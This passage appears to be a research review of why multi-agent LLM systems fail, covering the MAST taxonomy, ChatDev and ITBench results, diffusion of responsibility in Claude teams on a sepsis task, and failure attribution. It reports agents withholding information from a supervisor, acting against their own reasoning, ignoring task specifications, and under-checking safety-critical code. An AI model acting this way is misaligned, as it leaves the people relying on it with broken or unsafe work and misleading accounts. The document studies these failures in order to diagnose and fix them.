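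In CooperBench's expectation failures, by contrast, the partner had already supplied the fact. In one exchange, which Stanford HAI also reproduces, one agent warned the other that adding a particular section and data type would cause a conflict. The other replied that it would add the complete section, including that data type, so it isn't obvious that more information would have helped.

Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible, because models learn to distrust claims they cannot check, and an agent with a separate copy of the code cannot check what its partner reports. The improvement from a shared repository fits this idea. But sharing also lets agents repair conflicts themselves, so the improvement does not show that distrust was the problem.

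Researchers could help separate the two cases by pausing an agent just before it edits the code and asking what its partner has changed. A wrong answer would suggest that the agent never had the fact or had forgotten it. If the agent answered correctly but then wrote code for the old version, it would be making the same kind of mistake as GPT-6 Astra, which predicted which cabinet its partner would go to and then chose that cabinet for itself.

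## MAST: classifying what went wrong from transcripts

After an agent stops running, researchers can no longer question it and have to work out what went wrong by reading the transcript. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduces a standard set of labels for this, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). It has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification, which covers poor checking and stopping too early.

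Six experts developed the labels by reading 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines, and grouping the problems they found. Annotators then labelled 15 traces separately, in three rounds of five, and used their disagreements to revise the definitions, reaching an agreement of 0.88 (kappa).

### What kappa measures

Cohen's kappa measures how much two readers agree beyond what chance would produce:

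κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which the readers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, a project that reuses MAST's traces, provide a small example. They separately sorted 18 traces into four categories and agreed on 17. One of them put 4, 5, 1 and 8 traces in the categories, and the other put 4, 4, 2 and 8. Chance agreement is therefore

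*p*ₑ = (4×4 + 5×4 + 1×2 + 8×8) / 18² ≈ 0.31,

and κ = (0.94 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31), or about 0.92 before rounding.

Cemri and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 label more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks for building teams of agents. When they compared o1 with human annotators, the two agreed on 94% of decisions about whether a label applied, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77. Most labels do not apply to most traces, so two annotators who usually answer "no" will agree about 74% of the time by chance. About 17% of the labels o1 assigned were wrong according to the human annotators, and o1 missed 23% of the labels they assigned.

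The human kappa of 0.88 comes from only 15 traces, and the annotators had helped refine the definitions, so new annotators might agree less. Even perfect agreement would show that people apply the labels consistently, not that the labels identify the causes of failures.

MAST's groups would be more convincing if independent researchers arrived at the same ones. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) argue that this has happened in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a synthesis of 27 papers, but they built their groups from a list of categories that included MAST's, so some of the overlap was inevitable. The 14 modes also leave gaps. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that settled on a midpoint while seeking consensus, a behavior that did not fit any single mode cleanly.

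### Broken rules and poor communication

The table shows each mode's share of all the labels in MAST's data. A trace can have several labels, so these are not shares of traces.

| Group | Failure mode | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Disobeys its role | 1.5% |
| | Repeats steps | 15.7% |
| | Loses conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Does not know when to stop | 12.4% |
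| Misalignment between agents | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Does not ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholds information | 0.85% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Stops too early | 6.2% |
| | Checks nothing or too little | 8.2% |
| | Checks incorrectly | 9.1% |

Three of the modes in the first group concern the task rules most directly. One is disobeying the task specification. ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company, did this when it was asked for a chess game that accepts standard notation such as "Qd4" and wrote one that required coordinates. Another is disobeying a role, as when ChatDev's chief product officer sometimes made decisions that belonged to the chief executive. The third is not knowing when to stop, where an agent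 carries on after it has met the conditions for finishing.

These three modes make up about 26% of the labels. Failing to ask for clarification, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input make up less than 10%. An agent can break a rule that it understands, so these percentages don't show that misunderstood rules cause more failures than poor communication. The chess programmer, for example, may have misread the request, forgotten it, or found coordinates easier to program.

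The agent may also have received conflicting rules. Ishfaq and Melo examined 13 ChatDev traces and could not isolate a misunderstanding between agents in any of them, often because of one of the framework's settings. In one case, the task required a command-line program but the setting required a graphical interface, so the programmer could not have satisfied both.

The misalignment group also includes failures that are not coordination problems. An agent working alone can show its most common mode, acting against one's own reasoning. In Ishfaq and Melo's first inventory, 258 of the 423 traces with a misalignment label came from maths runs in which the model's only partner was a program that executed its code. They checked eight of these, and none involved a partner with beliefs or knowledge that the model could have misjudged.

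### One failed login

In one of Cemri and colleagues' examples, several labels can apply to the same mistake. A supervisor agent asks a phone agent to look up contact details and tells it to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent reads in the documentation that the username must be a phone number, but it tries the email address anyway without telling the supervisor. After several failed logins, the supervisor gives up.

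Cemri and colleagues use this trace to illustrate withholding information, and also note that the supervisor did not ask for clarification. At least two more labels seem to fit, because the phone agent acted against what it had just read and the agents repeated a step that had already failed.

In planning notation, the login has a precondition that the username is a phone number. The phone agent had read this, but the supervisor apparently did not know it. One sentence from the phone agent could have prevented all four errors, so counting labels overstates the number of separate problems. The labels also do not show why the phone agent did not tell the supervisor. It may have missed the conflict or thought it had to follow the supervisor's instruction.

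### Is the system or the model to blame?

Cemri and colleagues tried to fix two frameworks without changing the underlying model. In ChatDev, they first rewrote the prompts so that only an agent's superior could end a discussion. They then changed the workflow to repeat until the chief technology officer agent confirmed the program had passed its reviews. In AG2, which they used for maths problems, they added a section on verification to the prompt, and separately tried a team of a solver, a coder and a verifier. The table shows success rates.

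| Version | ChatDev: 32 programs | ChatDev: HumanEval | AG2 with GPT-4 | AG2 with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% | 84.8% | 84.3% |
| Better prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% | 89.8% | 89.0% |
| New team structure | 40.6% | 91.5% | 85.5% | 88.8% |

"Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" concludes that many failures come from the system's design, not just the model. The results partly support this, since the same model did better in a different system. However, the largest gain, in the first column, is from 8 programs to 13, which could be chance. ChatDev still failed on 19 of the 32 programs, and the experiment does not show whether a better design or a better model would have fixed those.

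The AG2 experiment also suggests that fewer failure labels do not always mean better performance, since the new prompt raised accuracy but seems to have raised the number of labels too.

### Fatal and harmless failures in IT operations

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the agent's design the same and changed the model. It applied MAST to 310 traces from ITBench, in which an agent investigates faults in computer systems. Recall is the share of the true causes that the agent found.

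| Model | Traces | Average recall | Failure modes per failed trace | Traces with lost history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 | 24% |

The model clearly matters here, because all three models ran in an agent built with the same software. Sebin and colleagues describe Gemini's failures as isolated and GPT-OSS's as cascading, with a small reasoning error early in a run leading to many others. This is plausible, but a count of failure modes does not show which error came first or whether it caused the rest. The agent appears to have worked alone, so labels from the misalignment group cannot be evidence of poor coordination in this study.

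Sebin and colleagues compared successful and failed traces to separate fatal failure modes from harmless ones. Repeating steps was mostly harmless and occurred in over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs. Engineers also repeat steps, such as rechecking a measurement to see whether a fix has worked. The modes that Sebin and colleagues call fatal include stopping too early, not knowing when to stop, losing the conversation history and drifting away from the task.

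They treat incorrect checking inconsistently, calling it the strongest predictor of failure but later listing it among the errors from which an agent can recover. It is also a poor candidate for a cause of failure, because an agent that confidently submits a wrong answer has almost by definition checked it incorrectly. Similarly, an agent may stop too early because it is already lost, in which case forcing it to continue would not help much.

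These models date from 2025. Newer ones have been tested on a later version of the benchmark, with a stricter measure that also penalises wrong accusations. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%. According to the benchmark's page on Hugging Face, GPT-5.5 scored 46% with an average of 31 turns per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30% with 83 turns. Models that investigated for longer tended to blame symptoms as well as causes. These scores do not show whether the newer models fail in the same ways.

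### From labels to skills and test questions

*TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, classifies failures by the skill the agent lacked. It analyses about 10,000 traces from seven models on four benchmarks, including τ²-bench and the household game ALFWorld. It divides failures into three types (planning and acting, monitoring, and judging the outcome) and links each type to skills such as tracking the state or following a policy.

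This is closer to the question of what an agent understands, since it separates losing track of the state from failing to follow a rule. It also requires inferring more from the trace. If an airline agent cancels a ticket it shouldn't have, the trace may not show whether it ignored the policy or misread the booking, because both would look like a failure to follow the policy.

Ishfaq and Melo turned failures into test questions, which could check such an inference. They kept a trace only if an agent had misjudged what a partner knew, believed or intended, and the trace showed what the agent should have done instead. Of 242 traces with a misalignment label, only 39 (16%) qualified. This is further evidence that the label covers much more than misunderstandings between agents.

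Even some of the 39 questions may be answerable without reasoning about what an agent believed. In one trace, a coder schedules a daily job by writing a time such as 09:30 in a field that accepts only a whole number from 0 to 23. A tester then checks the schedule without first checking the format. The question asks which format is valid, and a model can answer that from its knowledge of the scheduling software.

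Ishfaq and Melo also tried to train a small model on the questions, but the training barely changed the model, so the experiment does not show whether such questions can improve coordination.

### When checking is nobody's job

A label such as "checks nothing or too little" does not explain why nobody checked. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated one possible reason, *diffusion of responsibility*, in which agents in a team do not deal with a problem that they would deal with if working alone.

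In their main experiment, Claude models wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did all the work, or a project manager divided it among eight coders. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. In the test data, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the safety goal. The average cost would then be at least

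(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to give up one of the goals. The team's program caught a smaller share of cases than a lone agent's program did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6. The agents knew both goals, so ignorance of the task rules is an unlikely explanation.

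Another Claude model read the traces and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than lone agents. Across the models, lone agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams, but only 3.9 points higher after the researchers controlled for these behaviours, which therefore account for 84% of the gap.

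That figure needs some caution. Testing and noticing alone account for about 30% of the gap, and the rest comes from adding attempts at a fix, the behaviour closest to the final result. The model that labelled the traces also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

As in Yadav and colleagues' information-sharing game, the researchers' interventions are better evidence. One made a single coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file. Another had the manager write a document on safety requirements. With both, teams did about as well as lone agents. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The document alone improved results somewhat but hardly affected testing or noticing, so it probably worked by making the coders more cautious.

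Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap in a second task, where agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. In this task, the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview had the largest gap in the sepsis task but the smallest in this one, at three points. A team's behaviour on one task may therefore be a poor predictor of its behaviour on another.

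### Finding the agent and step responsible

To fix a team, developers want to know which agent made the decisive mistake, and when. Researchers define that mistake in different ways, and the failed login shows how much the definition matters:

- *DCFA* (2026) looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could have prevented the failure. That would be the supervisor's instruction to use an email address.
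- *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. That would be the supervisor's decision to give up, since the phone agent could have tried the phone number at any time before then.
- *Aegis* (2025) labels the first subtask that fails, which would be the login. This avoids counting the consequences of an early mistake as separate failures.

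The MAST label describes the phone agent's silence, which is not among these. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that labels for the decisive step are costly and often ambiguous, so a model's answer may be reasonable even when it differs from the answer key.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested recent models on Who&When, a benchmark of failed traces in which people marked the earliest decisive error. The shorter traces average 9 steps and the longer ones 29.

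| Model | Short traces: agent | Short traces: step | Long traces: agent | Long traces: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The models did far better than guessing, which would find the right step roughly 11% of the time in a 9-step trace and 3% in a 29-step one. But even the best of them named the wrong step in about half of the short traces and three fifths of the long ones. Naming the agent is easier because there are fewer agents than steps to choose from. Judging by the percentages, the test used only 63 short traces and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8 named the right step in just one more long trace than Opus 5.

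Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the internal activity of small open-weight models contains information about the error that is missing from their answers. Qwen 2.5 7B identified the step with the decisive error in 13% of short traces when it considered them one step at a time. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activity found it in 48%. The classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled traces, which the prompted model did not. It may partly have learned where in a trace the decisive error usually occurs.

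The researchers then strengthened the connection, while the model was answering, between the parts that attend to the faulty step and the parts that produce the answer. Accuracy rose to 30%, which suggests that the model had some of the information but did not use it. However, the researchers used labelled traces to help choose those parts, so this method had some of the same advantage.
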